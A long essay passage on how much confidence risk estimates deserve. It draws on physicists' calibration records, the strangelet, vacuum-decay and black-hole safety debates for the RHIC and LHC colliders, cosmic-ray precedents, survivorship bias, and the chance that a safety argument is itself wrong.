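Neither qualification helps much with an untestable disaster. People single out such questions because the usual clues may mislead, and experts get no regular feedback on them. Even with feedback, it would be hard to learn when 99.99 percent confidence is justified. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who made ten predictions a day at that level would be wrong only about once every three years.

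Physicists measure things and calculate their uncertainties, unlike people guessing about causes of death, but they too have consistently underestimated their errors. Henrion and Fischhoff (1986), in *Assessing uncertainty in physical constants*, found this by examining past measurements and recommended values of constants such as the speed of light. They used a *surprise index*, which is the percentage of true values that fall outside a range in which they should lie with 98 percent probability. The index is 2 percent for well-calibrated judgements, and it was typically between 20 and 40 percent in laboratory studies of ordinary people. Henrion and Fischhoff judged the pattern among physicists comparable to the one in the psychological research.

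A summary of the paper's reprint, *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (2012), describes two such errors. In 1912, Robert Millikan measured the charge of the electron by watching drops of oil. Fifteen years later, his result turned out to be wrong by three standard deviations because he had used a faulty value for the viscosity of air. In the second case, six measurements of a quantity in particle physics agreed reasonably well before 1973, but later, more accurate measurements differed from their average by about seven standard deviations. Nobody had traced the discrepancy to how the experiments were done. Agreement among experts was therefore a poor guide to the size of the error. Measurements of the speed of light made between 1935 and 1941 also converged on a wrong value, which was 17 kilometres per second too low.

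Bailey (2017), in *Not Normal*, examined far more data: 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities, from particle physics, nuclear physics, medicine and comparisons between laboratories. Each quantity had at least five independent measurements with stated uncertainties. He paired the measurements of each quantity and divided the difference between the two results by their combined uncertainty,

*z* = |*x*<sub>1</sub> − *x*<sub>2</sub>| / √(*u*<sub>1</sub><sup>2</sup> + *u*<sub>2</sub><sup>2</sup>),

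where *x*<sub>1</sub> and *x*<sub>2</sub> are the results and *u*<sub>1</sub> and *u*<sub>2</sub> their uncertainties. If scientists judged their uncertainties correctly and errors followed the familiar bell curve, *z* would exceed 5 about once in 1.75 million comparisons. It actually did so in 2.0 percent of comparisons in medicine, 2.4 percent in particle physics, 3.3 percent in nuclear physics and 12 percent between laboratories.

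The nuclear data come closest to testing a claim of 99.99 percent. On a bell curve, only about 6 comparisons in 100,000 would give a *z* above 4. In the nuclear data, 5 percent did. So a nuclear physicist who relied on the bell curve would have been about 99.99 percent confident that a comparison would give a *z* below 4, but would have been right about 95 percent of the time.

Bailey found that large errors become rarer much more slowly than a bell curve implies. On the curve that best fits the nuclear data, doubling the size of a large disagreement makes it only about four times rarer. On a bell curve, a disagreement with a *z* of 10 is more than a million billion times rarer than one with a *z* of 5. The bell curve is therefore tolerable for estimating how often moderate errors occur, but its estimates are absurdly low for the extreme errors that matter most here.

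Some of the large errors were blunders. In one comparison, a laboratory reported the radioactivity of a water sample as 139,352 units, give or take 0.82, when the true value was about 31. Others came from causes nobody had thought of. For years, physicists at a large European collider did not realise that electric current leaking from nearby railway lines was disturbing their magnets and affecting their measurements of a particle's mass.

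Large disagreements were far less common when Bailey looked at six leading national laboratories' measurements of physical standards, such as length and mass. But they returned when the same laboratories measured things like the mercury in salmon. This suggests that a person or laboratory that is well calibrated at one task may not be well calibrated at a new one.

### Beliefs that deserve more than 99.99 percent

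Confidence above 99.99 percent is sometimes justified. In a lottery where players choose six numbers out of 49, a ticket has one chance in 13,983,816 of winning the jackpot, so a buyer who is only 99.99 percent confident of losing is far too optimistic. Someone who bought one ticket for every combination and gave each a 1 in 10,000 chance would have to expect about 1,400 winning tickets, when only one can win.

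The same reasoning limits how much probability anyone can assign to imagined disasters. People could easily invent 20,000 ways for the world to end tomorrow, no two of which could happen together. These cannot all have a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening, because the chances would add up to 200 percent. We can therefore know without running an experiment that most of them must be much less probable than that.

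Well-tested laws of physics deserve this kind of confidence too. Nobody should assign even a 1 in 10,000 chance to the next kettle boiling without a source of energy, since people boil kettles many millions of times a day and would have noticed exceptions. Defenders of an experiment can fairly say that their safety argument rests on laws like these, and that studies of people guessing about causes of death are irrelevant to it.

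But a first-of-its-kind prediction lacks some of what makes predictions about the lottery and the kettle so secure. Lottery odds come from counting equally likely outcomes, and organisers have held enough draws to reveal any serious mistake in the method. The chance of winning also stays tiny even if the reasoning is wrong, because a rigged draw or a miscalculation would give the buyer little reason to expect this particular ticket to win.

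An error in the collider's safety argument could remove the reason for ruling out the disaster. Such an error matters less if the disaster requires several conditions. For example, the theorist's particle might have to exist, last long enough to meet other matter, and then attract it rather than repel it. If the argument is wrong about one of these conditions, the disaster would still require the other two. But if the whole case for safety depends on a single calculation, a mistake in it would leave no other reason to rule out the disaster.

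We can also trust the laws behind the kettle because the next kettle is like the previous ones. For two centuries, astronomers could predict eclipses from Newton's law of gravitation with far more than 99.99 percent confidence. The same law gave a slightly wrong orbit for Mercury, which moves closer to the sun, where gravity is stronger. The error did not make the eclipse predictions unreliable, but it shows that a law can deserve almost complete confidence under the conditions where people have tested it and less under other conditions. A safety argument for a new experiment often has to apply a law under untested conditions, and it also relies on a model of the experiment that may be much newer than the law.

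A wide margin can compensate for this. Millikan's error was three times his stated uncertainty, but it put his value for the charge of the electron off by only 0.6 percent, so an argument that needs the charge only to within a factor of ten would still have held. Even the laboratory with the radioactive water was wrong by a factor of about 4,500, whereas Bethe thought that the reactions he considered were at least 10<sup>14</sup> times too slow to cause an explosion. A margin that large can justify confidence well above 99.99 percent if no important process is missing from the calculation. The margin of less than three that Konopinski, Marvin and Teller found at their highest temperatures cannot do so by itself.

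The physicists could not show from their profession's record alone that arguments this careful fail less than once in 10,000 times. The rule of three applies to arguments as well as to machines, so they would need about 30,000 comparable arguments, all checked against what happened and none found wrong. No such collection exists for experiments that might end the world.

For some experiments, however, the trials may already have happened in nature. Cosmic rays have been striking the Earth, the Moon and the stars for billions of years, and physicists who defended the colliders made those collisions central to their case.

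## Evidence from nature in the collider safety debates

In July 1999, *Scientific American* printed a letter about the danger of black holes at a new particle collider. The physicist Frank Wilczek wrote a reassuring reply, but he also mentioned a "speculative but quite respectable possibility" that the machine might produce strangelets, small lumps of a new kind of stable matter. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) describes this remark as an apparent afterthought. Wilczek did not find a disaster plausible, but reporters soon asked whether the collider was safe.

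The machine was the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island, New York, which would smash gold nuclei together at nearly the speed of light. People later had similar fears about the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a far more powerful machine at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, and some of them went to court. Physicists defended both colliders partly with theory and partly with a *natural precedent*, a natural process that has already done what an experiment will do. The precedent here was cosmic rays hitting the Moon and the stars.

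### Strangelets, vacuum decay and black holes

Ordinary nuclei consist of up and down quarks. A *strangelet* would also contain many strange quarks, which are heavier. Nobody has found one, but some theorists have speculated that such matter might be more stable than ordinary nuclei. A strangelet with a positive charge would gather electrons and behave like an unusual atom. One with a negative charge would attract a nucleus, absorb it, capture electrons until its charge was negative again, and then absorb another. According to *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* (Dar, De Rújula and Heinz, 1999), this process would end with a ball that had about the mass of the Earth and a radius of about 100 metres.

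*Vacuum decay* would destroy much more than the Earth. Empty space may not be in its lowest possible energy state. If it isn't, a violent enough collision might create a small bubble of the lower state, which would expand at the speed of light and destroy everything in its path.

The third fear was a *black hole* that lasted long enough to swallow the planet. Brookhaven's director had asked four physicists, Wilczek among them, to review all three fears. Jaffe, Busza and colleagues dealt with black holes quickly in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*. On a scale where 1 means that gravity is strong enough to form a black hole, they put RHIC at 10<sup>-22</sup>, and even that figure assumes that all the energy of a collision is squeezed into an unrealistically small space.

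The four physicists spent most of their effort on strangelets, which are small lumps of strange matter. A disaster would require large lumps of strange matter to be stable, and strangelets to last long enough to do harm, have a negative charge, and be produced in a collision. The physicists thought each of these conditions unlikely, especially the last. Strangelets would be cold and loosely bound, whereas collisions between gold nuclei are extremely hot, so producing a strangelet this way would be like making an ice cube in a furnace.

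They also used experiments at lower energies to estimate roughly how often collisions would produce strangelets. In those experiments, each added proton or neutron made a clump of matter about fifty times rarer, and they assumed that each strange quark would make it about five times rarer still. On that pattern, a negative strangelet about as heavy as a neon nucleus would appear once in 10<sup>46</sup> collisions. RHIC would produce about 2 × 10<sup>11</sup> collisions in ten years.

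Jaffe and colleagues relied mainly on arguments like these. But the theory of quarks is hard to apply to complicated objects, and they trusted it only where it left a margin of many orders of magnitude. Natural collisions provided a check that depended less on theory.

### Collisions that have already happened

Cosmic rays are nuclei that travel through space, some with far more energy than any accelerator can supply. In 1983, when RHIC was only a proposal, Piet Hut and Martin Rees estimated the number of cosmic-ray collisions in our *past light cone*, the region from which light could have reached us by now. Jaffe and colleagues report that there have been about 10<sup>47</sup> collisions between heavy nuclei at RHIC's energy or above. If none of them started vacuum decay, the chance that RHIC will do so is below about 2 × 10<sup>-36</sup>. Counting only nuclei as heavy as gold raises the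 bound to 2 × 10<sup>-26</sup>.

Natural collisions closely match the experiment for vacuum decay, because a bubble would expand whether or not the colliding nuclei were moving past us at high speed. The match is poorer for strangelets and black holes. In a collider, two beams meet head-on with equal and opposite momentum, so whatever they create may be almost at rest. A cosmic ray usually hits a stationary nucleus, and the products continue at close to the speed of light.

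A fast-moving strangelet from a cosmic-ray collision would probably break apart when it hit another nucleus. Dar and colleagues estimated that it would have a fair chance of surviving only below about a tenth of the speed of light. A fast black hole without an electric charge would probably pass straight through the Earth, but a slow one might stay. The Earth could therefore have survived billions of years of cosmic rays because any strangelets or black holes they produced were moving too fast to do harm, and a collider could produce slower ones.

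### Bounds from the Moon and from the stars

The Moon has no atmosphere, so cosmic rays strike its surface directly, and its soil contains iron. Jaffe and colleagues calculated how many collisions between heavy nuclei had occurred there in 5 billion years. To allow for fast strangelets breaking up, they assumed that the Moon was a million times less sensitive as a test than it would be if none broke up. Since the Moon has not turned into strange matter, they could set upper bounds on the chance that RHIC would produce a dangerous strangelet in ten years.

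| Collisions on the Moon | Approximate number | Bound for ten years of RHIC |
|---|---|---|
| Iron on iron, at the energy of an older Brookhaven accelerator | 10<sup>28</sup> | 2 in 100 billion |
| Iron on iron, at RHIC's energy | 2 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 1 in 100,000 |
| Nuclei as heavy as gold on iron, at the older accelerator's energy | 10<sup>23</sup> | 2 in a million |
| Nuclei as heavy as gold on iron, at RHIC's energy | 2 × 10<sup>17</sup> | No limit |

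The bottom row comes closest to what RHIC would do, and it provides no reassurance. The four physicists gave most weight to the top row, because they expected strangelets to form more easily at lower energies and saw no important difference between iron and gold. They may well be right, but then the strongest bound depends on theory about how strangelets form. If collisions produced only slow strangelets, none of these bounds would hold, because every strangelet produced on the Moon would have been moving too fast to survive.

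Dar and colleagues avoided this problem by considering pairs of cosmic rays of similar energy that occasionally collide head-on in space, as the beams do in a collider. Let *p* be the chance that such a collision produces a slow strangelet. Over 10 billion years, these collisions would have left about 10<sup>-41</sup> *p* strangelets in each cubic centimetre of the galaxy. The gas that forms a star like the Sun originally fills about 10<sup>57</sup> cubic centimetres, so the star would contain 10<sup>16</sup> *p* strangelets on average. Just one could consume the star and release at least as much energy as a supernova.

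A typical galaxy has fewer than five supernovae every thousand years. Astronomers would have noticed if strangelets were increasing that rate by half, so *p* must be below about 10<sup>-19</sup>. For ten years of running RHIC, this gives the bound of 2 in 100 million that Kent used to illustrate the difference between a bound and an estimate. The bound would be a hundred times weaker under the physicists' most pessimistic assumption about how slowly the stars might burn up.

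The evidence from stars does not cover strangelets that last longer than about a ten-millionth of a second but much less than the millions of years in which a star forms, because they would decay harmlessly in space. At RHIC, they would have time to stop in the surrounding material and start growing. The evidence from the Moon does cover these short-lived strangelets, because any created there would also meet matter at once, but only if they were slow relative to the Moon. Neither bound therefore covers a short-lived strangelet that was slow relative to the collision, since it would be moving fast relative to the Moon.

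Jaffe and colleagues considered this combination highly contrived, and they correctly noted that evading a bound doesn't make a disaster more likely. But they conceded that a worst-case analysis left "no totally satisfactory, totally empirical limit" on the danger. *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (Kent, 2000) described several ways around the bounds, including some nobody had considered before. None of them affected the theoretical case against strangelets.

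### How much the Moon's survival rules out

Even if the assumptions behind the second row of the table are correct, the bound of 1 in 100,000 is weaker than it sounds. The four physicists obtained it by calculating how likely a disaster at RHIC would have to be for the Moon to have received *one* dangerous strangelet on average. But if strangelets arise independently, the Moon would still have had a 37 percent chance of receiving none. When the average is *m*, the chance of none is *e*<sup>−*m*</sup>, where *e* is about 2.718, so an average of one gives 1/*e*.

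Kent pointed this out in a note he added to his paper in 2015. On the assumptions of the second row, *m* is 100,000 times the chance of a disaster at RHIC, which gives the following results:

| Chance of a disaster at RHIC | Dangerous strangelets expected on the Moon | Chance that the Moon would have survived |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | about 1 in 10<sup>43</sup> |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | about 1 in 22,000 |
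| 3 in 100,000 | 3 | 5 percent |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 37 percent |
| 1 in a million | 0.1 | 90 percent |

The Moon's survival is overwhelming evidence against a risk of 1 in 1,000 but hardly any evidence against a risk of 1 in a million. By the rule of three, 95 percent confidence requires a bound of 3 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 100,000, but a factor of three matters little here. It matters more that an astronomically small chance in the top row does not rule out the risk in the bottom row, because a thousandfold change in the risk changes the exponent a thousandfold.

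Kent suspected that this had confused the four physicists when they wrote the first version of their review. That version's lunar bounds were ten times weaker, and it described bounds of about 1 in 10,000 and 2 in 100,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". It also called the result from the stars 100 million times better than safety required. But a bound 100 million times weaker than 2 in 100 million would have been consistent with near-certain destruction.

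After Kent objected, they withdrew these claims. In the revised review, they did not try to decide how high an upper limit would be acceptable, and they acknowledged that the bounds could fail under unusual assumptions. They still concluded that RHIC was safe, but based this more explicitly on theory. Kent thought this was an adequate scientific response, but he was less happy with the laboratory. He understood that it had gained approval partly because of the first version, and its website still directed readers to that version in April 2003.

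Dar and colleagues had made a related mistake when they wrote that it was "safe to run RHIC for 500 million years". If the risk were as high as their bound allowed, RHIC would produce an average of one dangerous strangelet in that time, and the chance of producing at least one would be 63 percent. The bound on the risk from a single ten-year run would be far lower, but Kent did not think even that was low enough by itself.

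### What nobody could have lived to see

Hut and Rees's argument about vacuum decay is vulnerable to a bias called the *survivorship effect*. If a bubble had reached the Earth, nobody would be here to count cosmic rays. Observers can exist only where the catastrophe has not happened, so they will find that they have survived however common it is. Tegmark and Bostrom's *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (2005) illustrates this with a universe in which vacuum decay sterilises a typical region every 10,000 years. A few regions would escape for billions of years by luck, and anyone who lived in one would see a long history without vacuum decay.

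For strangelets and black holes, they avoided the problem by looking at objects whose destruction would not have harmed the Earth. If Mercury or Neptune had collapsed in the past 4.6 billion years, astronomers could still detect its gravity but would no longer see a normal planet. Planets around other stars have not collapsed either, and many stars are more than 10 billion years old. The Moon is less suitable because Dar and colleagues thought that a planet might be converted in something like a supernova, and if that had happened to the Moon, it would probably have destroyed life on Earth.

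This method cannot work for vacuum decay, because the bubble would arrive at the same moment as the light from whatever it had destroyed. So Tegmark and Bostrom used the date at which the Earth formed. Suppose that vacuum decay strikes a given place at a constant rate, on average once every *τ* years. The chance that the place is still intact at time *t* after the Big Bang is *e*<sup>−*t*/*τ*</sup>. If *f*(*t*) is the rate at which habitable planets would form without vacuum decay, the number of observers whose planets formed at time *t* is proportional to

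*f*(*t*) *e*<sup>−*t*/*τ*</sup>.

If *τ* were short, nearly all observers would live on planets that formed early, before a bubble could destroy the region. The Earth formed fairly late, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. Using an existing estimate of *f*, Tegmark and Bostrom found with 95 percent confidence that *τ* is at least 2.5 billion years, and with 99.9 percent confidence that it is at least 1.1 billion years. They rounded the second result to a risk below 1 in a billion per year. According to the RHIC review, nature produces the dangerous collisions at least 1,000 times more often than accelerators do, so they concluded that accelerators add a risk of less than 1 in a trillion per year.

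In *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*, Kent called the use of the Earth's age a fundamental error. If a disaster, such as an asteroid impact, can destroy a planet only after it has formed, early and late planets face the same danger in each year of their existence. The date of the Earth's formation is therefore no evidence about how often such disasters happen.

That is right about asteroids, strangelets and black holes, but vacuum decay would prevent any planet from ever forming in the region it had destroyed. Tegmark and Bostrom needed the Earth's age only for vacuum decay, since other planets and old stars gave them evidence about the other risks. Their correction therefore seems to hold for the one risk that needs it, at least if the rate has been roughly constant. For vacuum decay, the inference from natural collisions to accelerators also has a much wider safety margin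 than they needed. On the figures in the RHIC review, natural collisions outnumber RHIC's by more than 10<sup>16</sup> to 1 each year, even among the heaviest nuclei.

Kent's other, stronger objection is that the factor of 1,000 does not hold for strangelets under the RHIC review's most cautious assumptions, which he reads as supporting a factor of only about ten. A bound of 1 in a trillion per year would then become 1 in 10 billion. Evidence from old planets and stars solves the problem of the survivorship effect, but not that of the difference in speed. Their survival shows that fast strangelets have not destroyed other worlds, but a collider might produce slow ones.

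### Three arguments about black holes

The physicists who reviewed RHIC had called strong gravity in an accelerator "a pipe dream" for the foreseeable future. Theorists then took more interest in the possibility that space has extra dimensions too small to see. In some theories with such dimensions, gravity becomes very strong at short distances, so the LHC might make microscopic black holes after all. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) describes how the safety case changed in response. In 2003, a CERN group accepted that the LHC might produce black holes but argued that they would evaporate at once. Some theorists then questioned whether evaporation was inevitable.

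*Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (Giddings and Mangano, 2008) therefore builds its case from a series of arguments, each made on the assumption that the previous one has failed.

The first argument was that any black hole made in a collider would evaporate. Stephen Hawking had calculated in the 1970s that black holes give off radiation and shrink, and several later derivations avoid the doubtful steps in his. There is also a more general reason to expect such a black hole to decay. In quantum mechanics anything that can decay does, and a black hole formed by two colliding quarks has no property that would prevent it from turning back into ordinary particles. Giddings and Mangano put the natural timescale for this at about 10<sup>-27</sup> seconds. But no experiment has detected Hawking radiation directly.

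Suppose black holes are stable. Most would start with an electric charge, because quarks have one. A charged object loses energy as it moves through matter, whatever is inside it. The Earth would stop charged black holes that weighed up to about half the maximum the LHC could produce, and the Sun would stop much heavier ones. Over billions of years, cosmic rays would therefore have left black holes trapped in both, yet neither has come to harm. So for charged products, the cosmic-ray evidence applies to colliders even though cosmic rays create fast products and colliders can create slow ones.

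The remaining possibility is a black hole that is stable but loses its charge. This combination is strange because a black hole would lose its charge by a process very similar to the one that makes it evaporate, and nobody has a consistent theory in which only one occurs. Giddings and Mangano considered it anyway. The black hole's growth rate would depend on the distance at which gravity changes from its unusually strong form to the ordinary one. If this distance is less than about 20 nanometres, roughly the width of a hundred atoms, a black hole inside the Earth would take longer to become dangerous than the solar system will last.

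If the distance is greater, a black hole might consume the Earth sooner. But cosmic rays would also have created such black holes in white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are remnants of dead stars dense enough to stop even a fast, neutral black hole. The black holes would then have destroyed these stars from within. Astronomers know of white dwarfs and neutron stars that have lasted a billion years or more, which rules out stable black holes of this kind for any distance above about 1.5 nanometres. Both halves of the argument apply between 1.5 and 20 nanometres, so a moderate error in either would not leave any distance uncovered.

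The physicists chose pessimistic assumptions throughout. They assumed that black holes would grow as fast as possible in the Earth and as slowly as possible in a dense star. They also assumed that the most energetic cosmic rays are mostly heavy nuclei, which would make fewer black holes, although there was growing evidence that they are mostly protons. Even then, most black holes from the LHC would be moving fast enough to escape the Earth.

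This is a better defence than the one for RHIC, where the survival of the Moon and the stars could not rule out a strangelet with two odd properties. A dangerous black hole at the LHC would have to violate what physicists expect of quantum mechanics, do so selectively, and still be consistent with the stars astronomers observe. The first two arguments rest on closely related physics, so they might fail together. The third depends mainly on how ordinary matter behaves at distances where physicists have tested it thoroughly, and does not require knowing what happens inside a black hole. The work itself could still contain a mistake, a possibility that Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg discussed in their critique of the LHC safety case.

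### Rees's caution and CERN's reply

Rees helped to invent the argument from cosmic rays, and he has also argued that physicists should be cautious about experiments that create conditions that have never occurred before, even in the cosmos. CERN replies that the LHC does not create such conditions. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) calculated in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* that cosmic rays had already produced the equivalent of about 100,000 complete LHC programmes on the Earth and a billion on the Sun. Across the visible universe, they produce the equivalent of more than 10 trillion such programmes every second.

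The two positions are compatible, because Rees's rule does not forbid an experiment whose conditions have already occurred in nature. They differ on how closely the natural event must match the experiment. CERN's totals count all collisions above a certain energy, which gives the LHC an enormous number of precedents. But the LHC also collides lead nuclei, and there are far fewer natural precedents for collisions of heavy nuclei at that energy that could produce slow strangelets. Dar and colleagues found that their margin of safety was about 53,000 times smaller for the LHC than for RHIC. By the same method, the risk from ten years of collisions could be limited only to about 1 in 1,000. They recommended finding better limits or relying more on the theory of such collisions.

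Ellis and colleagues could do the second with more confidence, because RHIC had by then been running for several years. Its measurements matched a simple model in which particles emerge from a furnace at about 1.6 trillion degrees. They also confirmed that protons and neutrons are spread more thinly in the hot matter at higher energies, which makes strangelets harder to form. The model also worked for RHIC's collisions of copper nuclei, which are close to iron in weight. The particles' speeds varied at least as widely as the lunar argument had assumed. These results suggested that the LHC would be less likely than RHIC to make a strangelet.

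Data of this kind are the most useful evidence that safe operation has provided. They could have indicated danger while everyone was still alive to read them, so the survivorship effect does not apply. Survival alone is much weaker evidence. RHIC began colliding gold nuclei in 2000 and the LHC began its high-energy programme in 2010, and neither has caused a disaster. By the rule of three, 25 safe years rule out only an annual risk above about 12 percent, and nobody had claimed that the risk was close to that high.

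Each larger collider raises the same questions. In *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production*, Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016) repeated the LHC analysis for a proposed collider with about seven times the LHC's energy. A cosmic ray needs about fifty times as much energy to match this collider as to match the LHC, because most of its energy goes into carrying the collision products forward. Such cosmic rays exist but are much rarer, so they provide fewer natural trials. Sokolov and Pshirkov looked for other places in the universe where black holes might have formed, and calculated how many the Earth would trap. In their abstract, they claim to have excluded only stable black holes with a charge.

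CERN has since studied a successor to the LHC in more detail. The *Future Circular Collider Feasibility Study Report* (2025) first plans a machine to collide electrons with positrons, at energies well below the LHC's, and leaves room for a proton collider in the same tunnel. The report's safety concept focuses on the first machine and on protecting the lives of people on the site and nearby. Only for the proton collider would physicists need to show again that similar collisions have happened often enough in nature, with products slow enough or targets dense enough for the comparison to hold.

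## The chance that the safety argument itself is wrong

Someone who follows every step of the collider reports and finds no mistake still has to allow for one that everyone has missed. In a 2010 article in the *Journal of Risk Research*, Ord and colleagues argued that the chance of such a mistake can matter more than any probability in the reports.

When experts calculate that a catastrophe has a probability of one in a billion, they are assuming that their argument is sound. They can allow for errors in parts of the argument, for instance by supporting a doubtful step in two ways. But they can't include the chance that the whole argument is wrong, because estimating that chance would take another argument, which might also be wrong.

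### What a reported probability leaves out

Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the event that the safety argument is sound. "Not *A*" is then argument failure. The experts supply *P*(*X* | *A*), the probability of the catastrophe if their argument is sound. People deciding whether to allow the experiment need *P*(*X*), the probability of the catastrophe all told. The laws of probability connect the two:

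*P*(*X*) = *P*(*X* | *A*) *P*(*A*) + *P*(*X* | not *A*) *P*(not *A*).

The first term covers the case where the argument is sound but the unlikely disaster happens anyway, and the second covers the case where the argument is unsound and the disaster happens.

Ord and colleagues take a report that puts the risk at 1 in a billion. They suppose that the argument looks very solid, with only a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw, and that even a flawed argument would leave only a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster. Then

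*P*(*X*) = 10<sup>−9</sup> × 0.999 + 10<sup>−3</sup> × 10<sup>−3</sup> ≈ 1.001 × 10<sup>−6</sup>.

The total risk is just over 1 in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the second term. If the experts refined their physics until the reported risk fell to 1 in a trillion, the total would hardly change.

When experts call a disaster impossible, as Bethe did with the burning atmosphere, they are claiming that *P*(*X* | *A*) is zero. That removes the first term but leaves the second unchanged.

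For most risks, analysts don't need to account for the chance that the safety argument is wrong. Adding 0.001 percentage points to a risk of 10 percent makes no practical difference, but it doubles a risk of 0.001 percent. The stakes matter too. A second analysis is worthwhile for an extra one in a million chance of a billion deaths, but not for the same chance of a house fire.

Ord and colleagues argue that when a reported risk is close to zero, correcting a hidden mistake will nearly always raise it, because the figure has almost no room to fall. The blogger Scott Alexander (2010) gives a fuller explanation in *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*. A mistake weakens an argument, which leaves people closer to what they would have believed without it. He imagines an election model that gives the incumbent 999,999,999 chances in a billion of winning. A programming bug could have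 pushed that number up or down, but someone who had never seen the model would give the incumbent roughly even odds, so anyone who learns that the model is worthless should move back towards even odds.

Alexander distinguishes internal confidence, the figure a model produces, from external confidence, which is how confident a sensible reader should be. In his most extreme example of confusing the two, a creationist calculated the odds against a living cell assembling by chance at 10<sup>4,478,296</sup> to 1, and took these as the odds that God had made it. The arithmetic may well be right, but the calculation assumes that all the parts of a cell came together at random, and the creationist ignored the possibility that life began some other way.

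### Theory, model and calculation

Ord and colleagues divide an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations. The *theory* is general background knowledge, such as Newton's law of gravitation. The *model* applies the theory to a particular problem. Astronomers who want to know whether an asteroid will hit the Earth have to decide, for example, which other planets to include and whether the asteroid's inner structure matters. The *calculation* gets an answer out of the model. If *T*, *M* and *C* stand for each part being good enough, then

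*P*(*A*) = *P*(*T*) *P*(*M* | *T*) *P*(*C*).

The last factor stands alone because people can do a sum correctly whether or not it is the right sum to do.

A theory or model only has to be *adequate*, meaning accurate enough for the question at hand, even if it is not true. Newton's law is adequate for most asteroids. This corrects an earlier version of the argument in Ord's 2008 blog post, *These are not the probabilities you are looking for*, which relied on errors of theory alone. He pointed out that physicists already know their theories are false, because relativity and quantum mechanics do not fit together, and that the LHC produces the small, dense, fast-moving objects for which both theories matter. On the later account, this is not enough to make the safety argument unsound. The theories would have to be wrong enough, and in the relevant respects, to make its particular predictions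 unreliable.

Ord and colleagues' main example of a failed theory is Lord Kelvin's estimate of the age of the Earth. In the nineteenth century, Kelvin assumed that the Earth had started out hot and used the temperature of the ground to calculate how long it had been cooling. His estimate was 20 to 40 million years, about a hundredth of the age geologists now accept. The usual explanation for his error, which Ord and colleagues repeat, is that nobody yet knew about radioactivity, which heats the rock from within.

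American Scientist's *Kelvin, Perry and the Age of the Earth* disputes this explanation. Adding radioactivity to Kelvin's calculation would not have fixed it. Kelvin had assumed that heat moves through the Earth only by slow conduction. In 1895, before anyone had discovered radioactivity, his former assistant John Perry argued that heat might travel much faster deep inside the planet, for example if the material there slowly circulated. Heat from below would then have kept the outer layers warm for far longer. Perry got an age of two or three billion years, according to John Lienhard of the University of Houston.

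So Kelvin's mistake was mainly in the model, which makes it a more worrying precedent. A critic had shown his contemporaries the flaw without using any new physics, but failed to convince them.

The example of a failed model comes from Los Alamos, the laboratory that had worked out whether the air would burn. On 1 March 1954, it tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific, in a test named Castle Bravo. Its scientists had predicted a yield of 6 to 7 megatons, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*, although other accounts give figures from 4 to 8. The actual yield was 15 megatons. Only 40 percent of the lithium in the fuel was lithium-6, according to Brookings' *Castle Bravo*. The designers had overlooked that fast neutrons would break up the rest, which was lithium-7, and produce tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses readily. Fallout reached several inhabited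 atolls within hours. Kunkle and Ristvet (2013), in *Castle Bravo Fifty Years of Legend and Lore*, count about 665 islanders who received too much radiation. The designers were expert physicists who knew the stakes were high, and the theory they relied on was sound.

As an example of a calculation error, Ord and colleagues cite the Mars Climate Orbiter, which NASA lost in 1999. One team's software reported the effect of the spacecraft's thrusters in pound-seconds, but the navigation software treated the numbers as newton-seconds. It therefore underestimated the effect by a factor of 4.45, according to the investigation report quoted in *Mars Orbiter Failure*. The error was simple, but the people responsible for finding such errors missed it. NASA's *The Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap* (2009) explains that the specification required metric units, that nobody confirmed that the software met it,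 and that several anomalies during the flight were possible signs of the problem.

### How often arguments fail

To estimate *P*(not *A*), Ord and colleagues first looked at how often journals retract papers. A study of a large biomedical database had found that journals retracted about 6 papers in 100,000. Its authors estimated that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. The lower end of that range is close to the actual rate in leading journals. *A Comprehensive Survey of Retracted Articles from the Scholarly Literature* reports that by 2011 *Science* had retracted 0.09 percent of its articles since 1980, and *PNAS* 0.08 percent.

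Retractions are a poor measure of how often honest arguments fail. Counting them all can overstate the failure rate, because journals also retract papers for misconduct, and a few serial offenders can account for many of those retractions. By the count that Ord and colleagues cite, 62 percent of retractions between 1982 and 2002 were for unintentional errors. Counting retractions can also understate the failure rate, because many mistaken papers are never retracted, either because nobody checks them or because the mistake seems too minor. Rates also differ by field. According to *The Retraction Penalty*, journals retracted 0.014 percent of biomedical papers but only 0.006 percent of papers in other natural sciences, including physics. Physicists may make fewer serious mistakes, or they may be less likely to retract them.

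Ord and colleagues used drug errors in hospitals to estimate how often calculations contain mistakes. Across several studies, staff made errors in a median of about 5 percent of drug administrations, and between 15 and 40 percent of those errors involved the dose. Staff therefore got the dose wrong about 1 to 2 percent of the time, even though a patient's life might depend on it. People who assess catastrophic risks are probably better at arithmetic and have more time, but Ord and colleagues doubted that their error rate was many orders of magnitude lower. They settled on a 1 in 1,000 chance of a mistake in each simple calculation.

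That number is a guess, and it is hard to say whether it is too high for physics. A nurse may work out a dose once, in a hurry, while physicists can repeat a calculation for months and publish it for rivals to criticize. But a dose takes a line or two of arithmetic, whereas a safety argument may take dozens of steps and a lot of computer code. Ord and colleagues also cite a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* in which about 11 percent of the statistical results contained errors. Most of these errors were slips in rounding or copying, which seldom change a paper's conclusion.

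The collider reviews are a more relevant sample, though a tiny one. Kent found mistakes in both papers that defended RHIC, and RHIC had been running for five years before Tegmark and Bostrom corrected the treatment of the survivorship effect. *The Black Hole Case* infers that the later paper by Giddings and Mangano might also contain serious undiscovered errors. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* suggests that the chance of an error in the LHC's safety assessment is something like 1 in 10 or 1 in 100.

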